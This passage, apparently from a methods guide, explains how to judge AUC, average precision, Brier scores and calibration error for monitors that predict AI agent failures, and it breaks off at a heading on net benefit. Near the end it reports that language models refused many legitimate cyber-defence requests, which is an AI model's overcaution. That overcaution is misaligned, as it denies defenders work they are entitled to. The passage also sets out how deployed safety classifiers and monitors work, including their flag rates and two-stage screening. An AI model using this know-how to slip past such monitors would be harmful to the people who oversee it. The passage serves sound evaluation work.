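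Readers can check whether the AUC of 0.171 comes from an unreversed score, because Kwon released the AG News results as a 2,000-row file and a script for recomputing the metrics. If the average confidence is lower on wrong answers than on right ones, the score was not reversed. Many authors don't publish anything that would allow this check.

Kwon also published results in which the index did worse than confidence. In *Collapse Index* (2025), a report on telemetry from a European Space Agency satellite mission, confidence had AUCs of 0.891 to 0.994 across three subsystems, while the index had AUCs of 0.669 to 0.754. A fourth subsystem had no errors, so there were no pairs from which to calculate an AUC.

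None of the predictions in those three subsystems flipped from one label to another, so an index that only counted flips would have given every case the same score and had an AUC of 0.5. The Collapse Index must therefore also respond to something else, perhaps shifts in confidence. If so, it overlaps with the baseline it is meant to beat. Outsiders can't easily check this because Kwon keeps the companion score's calculation proprietary.

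The index's best result is on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that a model labels as positive or negative. Kwon reports an AUC of 0.698 for the index and 0.515 for confidence, again with 46 errors in 500. The gap of 0.183 is larger than the margin of about 0.12 that applies without pairing, so the index probably contained information that confidence lacked on this dataset. The index seems to help with some models whose confidence is uninformative, but this is a much narrower claim than that it vastly outperforms confidence. Comparing the two signals together with confidence alone would show how much the index adds.

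### Rare failures and the precision-recall curve

Two monitors with the same AUC can differ greatly in how many failures they help an operator find. In the running example, with 100 failed and 1,900 healthy sessions, one monitor might rank 94 of the failures above every healthy session and the other six at the bottom. A second might rank 114 healthy sessions at the top, then all 100 failures, then the remaining healthy sessions. Both have an AUC of 0.94. An operator with time to review only the 100 highest-scoring sessions would find 94 failures with the first monitor and none with the second.

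Many researchers prefer the precision-recall curve when failures are rare because of examples like this. It plots precision, the share of alarms that are right, against recall, the vertical axis of the ROC curve. Researchers usually summarize it by the area under the curve (AUPRC), often calculated as average precision. If no scores are tied, this is the mean of the precision values at each failure, going down the ranking. In the seven-session table, the precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/5, which average 0.76. For the two monitors, average precision is 0.94 and 0.28.

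Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead when non-failures greatly outnumber failures, because even a low false-alarm rate can then produce many false alarms. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a method for classifying such data, makes the same criticism and warns that abundant normal cases may dominate the AUC. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports both ROC and precision-recall measures, because a model can have a high AUC and still be mostly wrong about the patients it ranks highest.

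Defenders of the AUC reply that rarity doesn't inflate it. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three classifiers of different skill on 10,000 cases each, with 1%, 10% or 50% of the cases positive. Over 1,000 repetitions, each classifier's typical AUC stayed the same at every level, while the area under its precision-recall curve changed drastically. Similarly, if each of the four non-failures in the table's seven sessions appeared ten times, the AUC would still be 0.75, but average precision would fall from 0.76 to 0.43. The monitor would be no worse at telling failures from non-failures, so average precision can't fairly compare monitors tested at different base rates.

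Richardson and colleagues trace the advice against the AUC to a passing remark in a much-cited paper by Davis and Goadrich, who gave an intuition for it but didn't test it. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found that authors often repeat the advice without a citation or cite papers that don't argue for it.

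McDermott and colleagues also define a mistake as a failure ranked immediately below a non-failure, which can be corrected by swapping the two. They proved that a correction raises the AUC by the same amount wherever the mistake is, but raises the area under the precision-recall curve more when the mistake is near the top of the ranking. The seven sessions contain two such mistakes, and correcting either one raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.83. Correcting the upper one (70 and 60) raises average precision from 0.76 to 0.87, while correcting the lower one (40 and 30) raises it only to 0.81.

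Whether AUC or average precision is the better measure depends on what the operator will do with the score. If a team can review only a few sessions a day, mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most, so average precision is the better guide. If a missed failure would be very harmful, the failures ranked near the bottom matter most, but average precision gives them the least weight.

Average precision can also favour some groups of cases over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly adjusted the ranking to improve either the overall AUC or the area under the precision-recall curve. Improving the AUC helped both groups about equally, while improving the area under the precision-recall curve mainly helped the group with more positive cases. In the more realistic version of the experiment, it also made the ranking within the other group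 worse. An author who tunes a monitor for average precision on both coding jobs, which often fail, and simple lookups, which rarely do, could end up with one that is poor at spotting failed lookups.

Richardson and colleagues suggest the partial AUC as a compromise for people who care mainly about the highest-scoring cases. It covers only the part of the ROC curve where the false-alarm rate is low, for example below 10%. It would distinguish the two monitors that both have an AUC of 0.94, and it doesn't vary with the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues reject it because the cut-off isn't based on the harm done by missed failures and false alarms, and because the partial AUC loses the full AUC's simple interpretation in terms of pairs.

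They also see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". In their view it measures discrimination, and critics fault it for omitting the costs of errors, which it was never meant to include. But they also hold that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, whether the outcome is rare or common. The version of their paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four essentials: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for cases with and without the outcome.

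The defenders are right that rare failures don't inflate an AUC, but the critics have a point that it can hide differences like the one between the two monitors. Average precision reveals that difference, though an operator can't tell from either measure how many false alarms to expect, as *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) points out in a study of software for detecting early cancer. The invented author could report average precision next to his AUC, along with the 5% expected from random scores. He could also state how many of his 100 highest-scoring sessions failed.

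## Brier score and ECE: what low values do and do not show

Unlike AUC, the Brier score and ECE compare the predicted probabilities themselves with what happened. Lower is better for both, but when failures are rare, even an uninformative forecast gets low values.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. For *n* cases, each with a predicted probability *p* and an outcome *y* (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), the formula is:

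Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ(*p* − *y*)²

A session with a predicted 70% chance of failing adds 0.09 to the sum if it fails (0.3²) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7²).

The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that only the true probabilities minimise its expected value. Suppose a session's true chance of failing is *q*. It fails with probability *q* and then costs (1 − *p*)², and otherwise it costs *p*². The average of the two simplifies to:

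expected score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The author's prediction affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. For a session with a true risk of 10%, predicting 10% gives an average score of 0.09, and predicting 20% gives 0.10. Some reasonable-looking measures don't give the best average score to the true risk. If the score used absolute differences instead of squared ones, predicting 10% would average 0.18 and predicting 0% would average 0.10, so an author would score better by predicting no risk.

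The property is useful against overfitting, which tends to make predictions too extreme. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* describes an experiment by Hilden and Gerds, who built a "greedy" decision tree prone to overfitting and a "modest" one less prone to it. On new data, the modest tree had the better Brier score, but the greedy tree had the better net reclassification improvement.

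### The constant forecast as a benchmark

Anyone who knows the base rate *b* can get a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*) by predicting *b* for every session, even though this doesn't distinguish between sessions.

| Base rate | Brier score of the constant forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.0475 |
| 1% | 0.0099 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 |

The benchmark for the invented author's 0.030 is therefore the constant forecast's 0.0475. The usual measure of improvement is the Brier skill score, which Van Calster and colleagues call the scaled Brier score. It equals one minus the ratio of the two scores, so 0 means no better than the constant forecast and 1 means perfect. Here it is 1 − 0.030/0.0475, or about 0.37, which means the author's squared error is a little over a third lower than the constant forecast's. If only 0.1% of sessions had failed, a score of 0.030 would be about thirty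 times the constant forecast's.

A reader can't interpret a Brier score without the base rate. *Causal-Audit*, for example, reports scores of 0.068 to 0.092. These would be much better than always forecasting the base rate if half the cases failed, but little or no better if a tenth did.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score has three parts. Put all the cases with the same prediction into one group. Then:

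Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), the score of the constant forecast.
- Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's observed failure rate and the base rate. It is high when the predictions separate risky cases from safe ones.
- Reliability is the average squared distance between each group's prediction and its observed failure rate. Despite the name, lower is better, and 0 means perfect calibration.

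Suppose the invented author's score produced only three different predictions:

| Prediction | Sessions | Failures | Observed rate | Reliability (sum) | Resolution (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 50 × 0.10² = 0.50 | 50 × 0.75² = 28.125 |
| 14% | 400 | 60 | 15% | 400 × 0.01² = 0.04 | 400 × 0.10² = 4.000 |
| 2% | 1,550 | 0 | 0% | 1,550 × 0.02² = 0.62 | 1,550 × 0.05² = 3.875 |
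| All | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 1.16 | 36.000 |

Dividing the sums by 2,000 gives a reliability of 0.0006 and a resolution of 0.0180. The Brier score is 0.0006 − 0.0180 + 0.0475 = 0.0301. These predictions also have an AUC of 0.94 and an ECE of 0.02, so they match all three of the author's headline figures.

Correcting the miscalibration completely would lower this Brier score by only about 2%, from 0.0301 to 0.0295, even though the group given a 2% chance of failure had no failures when 31 were expected. When failures are rare, a low Brier score is therefore poor evidence of good calibration.

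### What perfect predictions would score

A skill score of 0.37 could be close to the best anyone can achieve. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) simulated outcomes from known probabilities so that he could score predictions equal to those probabilities. In one simulation, the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In two others, he used models fitted to a US health survey to set the true probabilities of smoking and of having osteoporosis. The table gives his median scores for 1,000 cases, next to the constant forecast's score at each base rate.

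| Simulated outcome | Base rate | Constant forecast | Perfect predictions | Predictions 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread risks | 50% | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| Smoking | 26.3% | 0.194 | 0.168 | 0.178 |
| Osteoporosis | 7% | 0.065 | 0.054 | 0.064 |

Even perfect predictions, which match the true risk exactly, have a Brier score above 0, because a session with a true risk of 30% will either fail or not, and no forecaster can know which. Their expected score is the average of *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the true risk. For risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is 1/6, or 0.167. The perfect smoking predictions have a skill score of only about 0.13. A low skill score can therefore mean that the outcome is hard to predict from the available signals, rather than that the model is bad.

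The table also shows why readers shouldn't compare Brier scores across datasets. The osteoporosis predictions that are 0.1 too high get a score of 0.064, far better than the 0.168 for the perfect smoking predictions. Comparisons can be unfair even when the base rates match. With a base rate of 50%, perfect predictions score 0.25 if every case has a risk of one half, 0.167 if the risks are evenly spread, and 0 if every outcome is certain in advance.

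A Brier score of 0 requires every prediction to be exactly 0 or 1 and correct. In an earlier version of the paper, Hoessly says such a score may indicate overfitting or an error. In the published version, Hoessly (2026) suspects a misspecified model or a numerical error, but grants that a genuine score of 0 can't be ruled out. With AI telemetry, a Brier score near 0 can also mean that the monitor is detecting failures that have already happened.

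Even on the same data, a reader may prefer the model with the higher Brier score. Hoessly repeats an example in which an event has a 10% chance of happening. A model that predicts 0% has an expected score of 0.1, and one that predicts 25% has an expected score of 0.1125. If the event is a failure, an operator might well prefer the 25% prediction, because predicting 0% rules out a failure that happens one time in ten. The Brier score also treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size alike. In the simulation with evenly spread risks, predictions that were all 0.1 too high scored 0.176, the same as predictions that were 0.1 too high or too low at random.

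Chance also affects scores, especially in small samples. When Hoessly simulated 300 cases with true risks between 0 and 20%, perfect predictions scored worse than the constant forecast in 6% of the simulations. He recommends comparing models only within one population. In the published version, he adds that authors can use the constant forecast as a baseline and should report a margin of error found by resampling.

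### How ECE depends on the bins

To calculate ECE, an author sorts the predictions into bins, compares the average prediction with the observed failure rate in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × |observed rate in bin *k* − average prediction in bin *k*|

Researchers usually choose 10, 15 or 20 bins, but there is no consensus on the number (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022, *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*). The bins can have equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, or hold equal numbers of cases.

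With ten bins of equal width, the three groups in the invented example fall into separate bins. The 70% predictions imply 35 failures, but 40 occurred, a gap of 5. The 14% predictions imply 56 failures, but 60 occurred, a gap of 4. The 2% predictions imply 31 failures, but none occurred, a gap of 31. The ECE is (5 + 4 + 31)/2,000 = 0.020.

With five bins, the 14% and 2% predictions share the bin from 0 to 20%. Together they imply 87 failures, but only 60 occurred, so the gap is 27 and the ECE falls to (5 + 27)/2,000 = 0.016. With a single bin it would be 0.011. The ECE falls even though the predictions and outcomes are the same, because wider bins let overestimates and underestimates cancel.

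A low ECE can hide serious miscalibration because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel out. Suppose 100 sessions have a predicted failure risk of 12% and 20 of them fail, while another 100 have a predicted risk of 18% and 10 of them fail. If all 200 sessions are in one bin, the average prediction and the failure rate are both 15%, so the ECE is 0. If the two groups are in separate bins, each is off by 8 percentage points and the ECE is 0.08.

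Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, with unlimited data, the binned calibration error is never larger than the true error. They also recalibrated an image classifier on 20,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet, chose the bins with another 5,000 and measured the error on a further 25,000. With 15 bins, a common choice, the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. They averaged squared gaps and took the square root, whereas the formula above uses absolute gaps. Authors call both versions ECE, so a reader should check which one a paper uses before comparing figures.

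A low ECE also doesn't require any ability to tell cases apart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) and *JUCAL* (2026) point out that a constant forecast at the base rate has an ECE of zero. When failures are rare, even a wrong constant can have a low ECE. Predicting 3% for every session in the invented example gives an ECE of 0.02, the same as the author's, and predicting 0% gives 0.05. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) similarly notes that uniformly high confidence can give a highly accurate system a deceptively low ECE. It helps to compare the ECE with the base rate, because an average miss of 2 percentage points is small next to a base rate of 50% but is two fifths of a base rate of 5%.

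### Why calibrated models have a non-zero ECE

If 20 sessions each have a 10% chance of failing, two will fail on average, but the actual number will often be one or three. ECE counts either result as a gap. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling and push the ECE upwards.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, each time with 200 cases and 15 equal-width bins. The measured calibration error was consistently large, although the true error was zero. In another simulation, they needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a miscalibration of 2%. With fewer than 500 cases, they could reliably detect miscalibration only if it was more than 10%.

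Their detection test used predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1. Outcomes vary less when most predictions are near zero, as the invented author's are, so his ECE is less noisy. If the true risks in his three groups were 80%, 15% and 0%, and he had predicted them exactly, his ECE would still average about 0.004 with independent sessions. If all the sessions in a run shared the same prediction and outcome, his data would amount to only 160 cases, and the average would be about 0.014. His ECE of 0.02 would then be hard to distinguish from perfect calibration.

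ECE can thus be too low because of binning or too high because of chance. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls these errors the binning bias and the statistical bias. More bins reduce the binning bias but leave fewer cases in each bin, which increases the statistical bias. For ten bins and 2,000 independent cases, the paper's formula gives a worst-case bound of about 0.08 on the average statistical bias. This bound is four times the invented author's ECE, although the actual bias is often much smaller.

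Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins increases with sample size, and that bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased results than bins of equal width. This matters when failures are rare, because most predictions then fall into the lowest equal-width bins. In the invented example with five equal-width bins, 1,950 of the 2,000 sessions fall into one bin.

### Recalibrating on the test data

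An author can lower the ECE to zero without improving the score's predictions for new cases. Kängsepp and colleagues proved that computing a binned ECE is equivalent to fitting a correction to the test data and measuring the correction's average size. Applying that correction to the same data therefore removes the gaps that the ECE measures.

If the invented author replaces his predictions of 70%, 14% and 2% with the observed rates of 80%, 15% and 0%, his ECE on those 2,000 sessions becomes exactly 0, whichever bins he uses. The AUC doesn't change, and the Brier score falls only to 0.0295. He has learned nothing about how well the new predictions will match outcomes in other sessions, and he now claims that 1,550 sessions had no chance of failing.

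A simpler correction, such as fitting an S-shaped curve (Platt scaling), usually leaves some error but still gives better results on the data used to fit it than on new data. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, with a similar method on the same 894 women they had used to test it, and every strictly proper measure improved. They did this openly to show how the measures respond to recalibration.

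Recalibration is good practice when the author fits the correction on one set of cases and reports the ECE on another, as Kumar and colleagues did with their images. An author who reports an ECE should therefore say which cases they used to fit the correction. For the invented author, no run should have sessions in both sets.

### Calibration plots, slope and intercept

Van Calster and colleagues consider a calibration plot with confidence intervals the key tool for assessing calibration. The plot has the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed failure rate on the vertical axis, so perfect calibration lies on the diagonal. Unlike ECE, it shows where the predictions are too high and where they are too low. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) recommends placing each point at the average prediction in its bin, because the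 centre of the bin can be misleading if the predictions are bunched at one end.

For the invented author, the 95% interval for the observed rate is about 67% to 89% in the 70% group and 12% to 19% in the 14% group. Both intervals include the predicted rate. In the 2% group, where nothing failed, the upper limit is about 0.2%, so the prediction looks clearly too high. But these intervals assume that sessions are independent. If the 1,550 sessions came from about 124 runs that each succeed or fail as a whole, the upper limit would be about 2.4%, and this gap could also be due to chance.

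Three simple figures summarise the direction of the error:

- The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of failures by the sum of the predicted probabilities. The invented author's is 100/122, or 0.82, so his predictions are too high overall.
- The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error on the log-odds scale. The ideal is 0, and a positive value means the predictions are too low on average.
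- The calibration slope measures their spread. The ideal is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the base rate.

ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93 (95% interval for the slope 0.83 to 1.05), so its predictions were too low but had about the right spread. Knowing this is much more useful for repairing the model than knowing its ECE. Errors can still cancel out and leave a good slope and intercept, but a calibration plot can reveal them, for instance if predictions are too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends.

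A calibration plot can look good even when the predictions are wrong for particular kinds of case. A monitor might predict 10% for both coding jobs and simple lookups when the true rates are 18% and 2%. With equal numbers of each, the average true rate is 10%, so the plot would look perfect. Van Calster and colleagues drew separate plots for women before and after menopause, and the developer of an agent monitor could draw one for each type of task.

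Tests of whether a model is calibrated are less helpful. A poorly calibrated model can pass in a small sample, and a good model can fail in a very large one because of a trivial error. Van Calster and colleagues warn that authors sometimes present a pass as proof of good calibration.

### Debiased and bin-free estimators

Debiased estimators estimate how much chance has inflated each bin's squared gap and subtract that amount. Kumar and colleagues proved that such an estimator needs far fewer cases than the ordinary one when there are many bins. Roelofs and colleagues compared a debiased estimator with their own method, which uses the largest number of bins for which the observed rate still rises from each bin to the next. Their method was more accurate for realistic, imperfectly calibrated models, while the debiased estimator was more accurate for perfectly calibrated ones. Both were better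 than the usual ECE, but an author doesn't know beforehand which kind of model they have.

A margin of error would also help. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues developed one for a debiased, squared version of ECE in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2026). If the interval includes zero, the author can say that the data don't distinguish the model from a calibrated one. The researchers also found that ordinary resampling gives intervals that miss the true error too often, especially when that error is small. Resampling whole runs would account for the grouping in the invented author's sessions but wouldn't fix this problem.

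*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends Murphy's reliability, the calibration part of the Brier score, and calls it binning-free. Its definition uses no bins, but if almost every session has a different prediction, an author still has to group or smooth the predictions to estimate the failure rate at each one.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate calibration error by fitting a correction to four fifths of the test data and measuring how much it improves the predictions for the remaining fifth. They repeat this for each fifth and average the improvements. If the predictions were already calibrated, the correction can improve them only by chance. Because the correction is fitted without the cases used to judge it, the estimate is, on average, no higher than the true calibration error.

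They tested the method on 176 two-class models, generating new outcomes from known probabilities so they knew the true calibration error. For the absolute version of the error, the typical V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true value. Variants of the method overestimated the error in 13% to 34% of trials, while most methods that fit and measure on the same cases overestimated it in 69% to 98%. However, an ordinary ECE with 15 bins of equal size was about as accurate overall. Many of the models were already well calibrated, and the "true" probabilities came from another AI model, so the ranking of methods might differ elsewhere.

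The direction of V-ECE's bias matters more than its accuracy for judging a safety claim. A high value is good evidence that the predictions are miscalibrated, but a low value is weaker evidence that they are calibrated, because the correction may have missed part of the error.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) describes rankECE, a measure of calibration error that needs no bins. It sorts the cases by predicted probability, subtracts each case's prediction from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and averages the products. If the predictions are calibrated, the products average zero. If the predictions in some range are too low, neighbouring differences there tend to be positive together, which raises the average. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error.

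It has been proved that no method can estimate calibration error reliably without assumptions, however large the sample, because failure rates might jump between almost identical predictions and no finite dataset can rule this out. If the rates change fairly smoothly, rankECE comes close to the true error. Its guarantee does not require smoothness but is loose in practice. For 2,000 cases, the 95% margin is about 0.07, which is more than the constant forecast's entire Brier score at a 5% base rate. The method also assumes that cases are independent. Sessions from one bad run would probably have similar scores and end up next to each other in the sorted list, which could make a calibrated model look miscalibrated.

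### Reading the three figures together

The table compares six sets of predictions for the invented author's 2,000 sessions.

| Predictions | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 14% and 2%, as before | 0.94 | 0.0301 | 0.020 |
| 80%, 15% and 0%, recalibrated on the same sessions | 0.94 | 0.0295 | 0 |
| 0.7%, 0.14% and 0.02%, the original predictions divided by 100 | 0.94 | 0.0496 | 0.049 |
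| 5% for every session | 0.50 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| 3% for every session | 0.50 | 0.0479 | 0.020 |
| 0% for every session | 0.50 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

No single metric is enough. An ECE of 0.020 can come from a score that ranks sessions well or from one that gives every session the same number. An AUC of 0.94 is possible even when the probabilities are a hundred times too small. The invented author's three figures together rule out both a constant score and probabilities that far off. On his logs, the score ranks failures well, and his probabilities are moderately better than predicting the base rate for every session.

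A high AUC with a Brier score at or above *b*(1 − *b*) suggests that the ranking is useful but the probabilities are wrong, and a reader should ask how the author converted scores into probabilities. If the ECE is near zero and the Brier score is close to *b*(1 − *b*), the predictions may hardly vary. If the ECE is much lower than chance would normally produce, such as 0.001 from a few hundred varied predictions, the author may have recalibrated on the test data. If the Brier score is near zero, a reader should ask whether the framework's score and the failure label share an input, or whether the failures had already happened when the predictions were made.

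Some combinations of scores are impossible if they all come from the same cases. An ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score, so an ECE of 0.10 can't go with a Brier score of 0.005. A Brier score of 0.002 on the 2,000 invented sessions would mean a total squared error of 4. Each session on the wrong side of 50% adds at least 0.25, so there could be at most 16 of them, and the AUC would have to be at least 0.84. An author who reported an AUC of 0.70 with that Brier score must have made a mistake or computed the two figures on different data.

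## Base rates and the cost of false alarms

Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of a monitor's alarms that are real. It depends on the monitor's sensitivity (the share of failures it flags), its false-positive rate (the share of non-failures it flags) and the base rate of failures.

Suppose the scores of failed and healthy sessions in the invented example follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.94, a threshold that flags 10% of the healthy sessions catches 82% of the failures. The author's logs contain 100 failed sessions and 1,900 healthy ones, so the monitor flags 82 failures and raises 190 false alarms. About 30% of its 272 alarms are real.

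Call the sensitivity *s*, the false-positive rate *f* and the base rate *b*. A randomly chosen session is a flagged failure with probability *s* × *b* and a false alarm with probability *f* × (1 − *b*), so:

share of alarms that are real = *sb* / [*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

The table applies the same threshold to 100,000 sessions at four base rates.

| Base rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
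|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41,000 | 5,000 | 89% |
| 5% | 4,100 | 9,500 | 30% |
| 1% | 820 | 9,900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 82 | 9,990 | 0.8%, or about 1 in 120 |

The AUC is 0.94 in every row. The operator could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but would then miss more failures. For half the alarms to be real at a base rate of 0.1%, the threshold would have to be so high that the monitor caught only about 4% of the failures.

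When failures are rare, the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, but the monitor adds little to that accuracy. At a base rate of 0.1%, 99.9% of all sessions are healthy, compared with 99.98% of unflagged sessions.

The 30% figure is also based on sessions, and an operator may care more about runs. If the 190 false alarms were spread evenly across the 152 healthy runs, every healthy run would have at least one. At most 8 of the runs with an alarm, about 5%, would then be bad, which is no better than picking runs at random.

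### Axelsson's argument

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before anyone monitored AI agents. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small office network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so only 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion.

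Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, just 66% of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic sensitivity of 70%, the share would be 58%. Sensitivity makes little difference because harmless records are so numerous that the share depends mainly on the false-positive rate. Axelsson also grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would then produce 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so about 2% of the alarms would be real.

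Axelsson doubted that a security officer would keep investigating alarms if half of them were false. No one had tested this for intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and other plants. He also assumed his base rate, but anyone can put different numbers into the formula, and the argument holds whenever harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones.

AUC is a poor guide to performance under these conditions. False-positive rates below 1 in 100,000 take up a hundred-thousandth of the width of the ROC plot, so a detector's performance in that range hardly affects the area under the curve. When Axelsson compared published test results with his requirement, several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, though a few came close to meeting it.

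He also suspected that the largest of those tests, run for the US defence research agency DARPA, understated the false alarms. The testers had varied the attacks between the training and test data but, as far as he could tell, not the ordinary traffic. A detector that recognised only a narrow range of ordinary traffic would do well in such a test and then raise alarms at anything new. He couldn't check this because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data.

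### Correcting for a new base rate

The data behind a risk score often contain a much higher share of failures than the system will produce in use. Some authors stress-test the system, as Bousetouane did with his traps, or inject faults, as Dubey did. Others collect incident reports, keep full logs only when something goes wrong, or build a sample with equal numbers of failures and non-failures.

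Enriching a test sample with failures is reasonable because, at a base rate of 0.1%, an author would need about 100,000 ordinary sessions to observe 100 failures. But a predictive value or failure probability from the enriched sample should not be quoted as if it applied to ordinary use. When the monitor in the table raises an alarm, it would be right 89% of the time on a balanced sample, but 0.8% of the time on a system that fails once in a thousand sessions.

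If the author knows both base rates, a simple formula moves a predicted probability from one to the other. It uses odds, the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate)

At a base rate of 5% the odds of failure are 1 to 19, and at 0.1% they are 1 to 999. Adjusting a prediction from the first base rate to the second therefore multiplies its odds by 19/999, or about 0.019. A predicted 50% has odds of 1, so it becomes about 2%, and a predicted 70% becomes about 4%. This adjustment doesn't change the AUC.

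The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds of failure after seeing a score equal the base-rate odds times a likelihood ratio, which is how often that score occurs among failures divided by how often it occurs among non-failures. The correction replaces the base-rate odds and keeps the likelihood ratio, so it assumes that only the proportion of failures differs between the old and new settings. Each score must be as common among failures in the new setting as it was in the old one, and likewise among non-failures.

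Adjusting results for the base rate often fails when the author produced the failures on purpose. Dubey's monitors did far worse on natural failures than on injected ones, and adjusting the base rate could not correct for that difference.

The false alarm rate can also change when the non-failures change. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of when AI agents use tools, a simple text classifier separated harmful requests from neutralised versions of them with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98. This was easy because the neutralised versions no longer mentioned the harmful topic. The researchers then wrote 296 harmless requests on the same topics, such as requests for educational material. A classifier that used the model's internal states flagged 91% to 100% of them with its threshold unchanged.

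After retraining with these harder examples, the classifiers caught at least 98.4% of the harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 5%. The researchers could fix the failure only because they had collected the right kind of harmless request. An author who had tested only easy harmless requests would have used a false-positive rate far too low in the formula.

In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) analysed 2,390 requests to language models from a student cyber-defence competition. All came from people legitimately defending their systems, so every refusal was a false alarm. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, but 43.8% of those about making systems more secure and none of those about analysing logs. They were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request if it contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". The same models would therefore give a team that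 mostly secures servers a much higher false-positive rate than a team that mostly reads logs.

### False alarms in deployed safety classifiers

Some developers publish figures from real traffic, which are better evidence about false alarms than a benchmark. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop people extracting dangerous information from its Claude models, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. The system ran in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025, and flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

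Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the same figure as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". A flag rate covers all queries and includes correct alarms. If harmful queries are rare, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, so the looser description doesn't make the system look better than it is. But neither rate gives the share of alarms that are real. In a million queries, the system would flag 500. If 100 queries were attacks and the system caught every attack, one alarm in five would be real. If only 10 were attacks, one in fifty would be real.

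The system uses two stages to limit compute and false alarms. A classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to one that needs more, and the system flags about one in 110 of those exchanges. The second classifier works at a higher base rate because the first has already removed most of the harmless traffic. An agent monitor could do the same, provided its second check doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first.

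A higher false-positive rate may be tolerable if an alarm only prompts a review. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* (2026) reports on a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding and flags cases for investigation, without blocking anything. On Claude Fable 5, the system caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

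With those figures, about 7% of alarms would be real if one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, and less than 1% if one in 10,000 were. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it would overstate the true sensitivity if both classifiers miss the same harmful conversations.

Relative improvements are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity than before. In a million harmless requests, that could mean a fall from 10,000 false alarms to 4,000, or from 500 to 200. Part of the improvement comes from a change in the rules. The newer model is now allowed to help people find software vulnerabilities, so the labels for some requests changed from prohibited to allowed, in addition to the changes in the classifier.

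### Net benefit and decision curves

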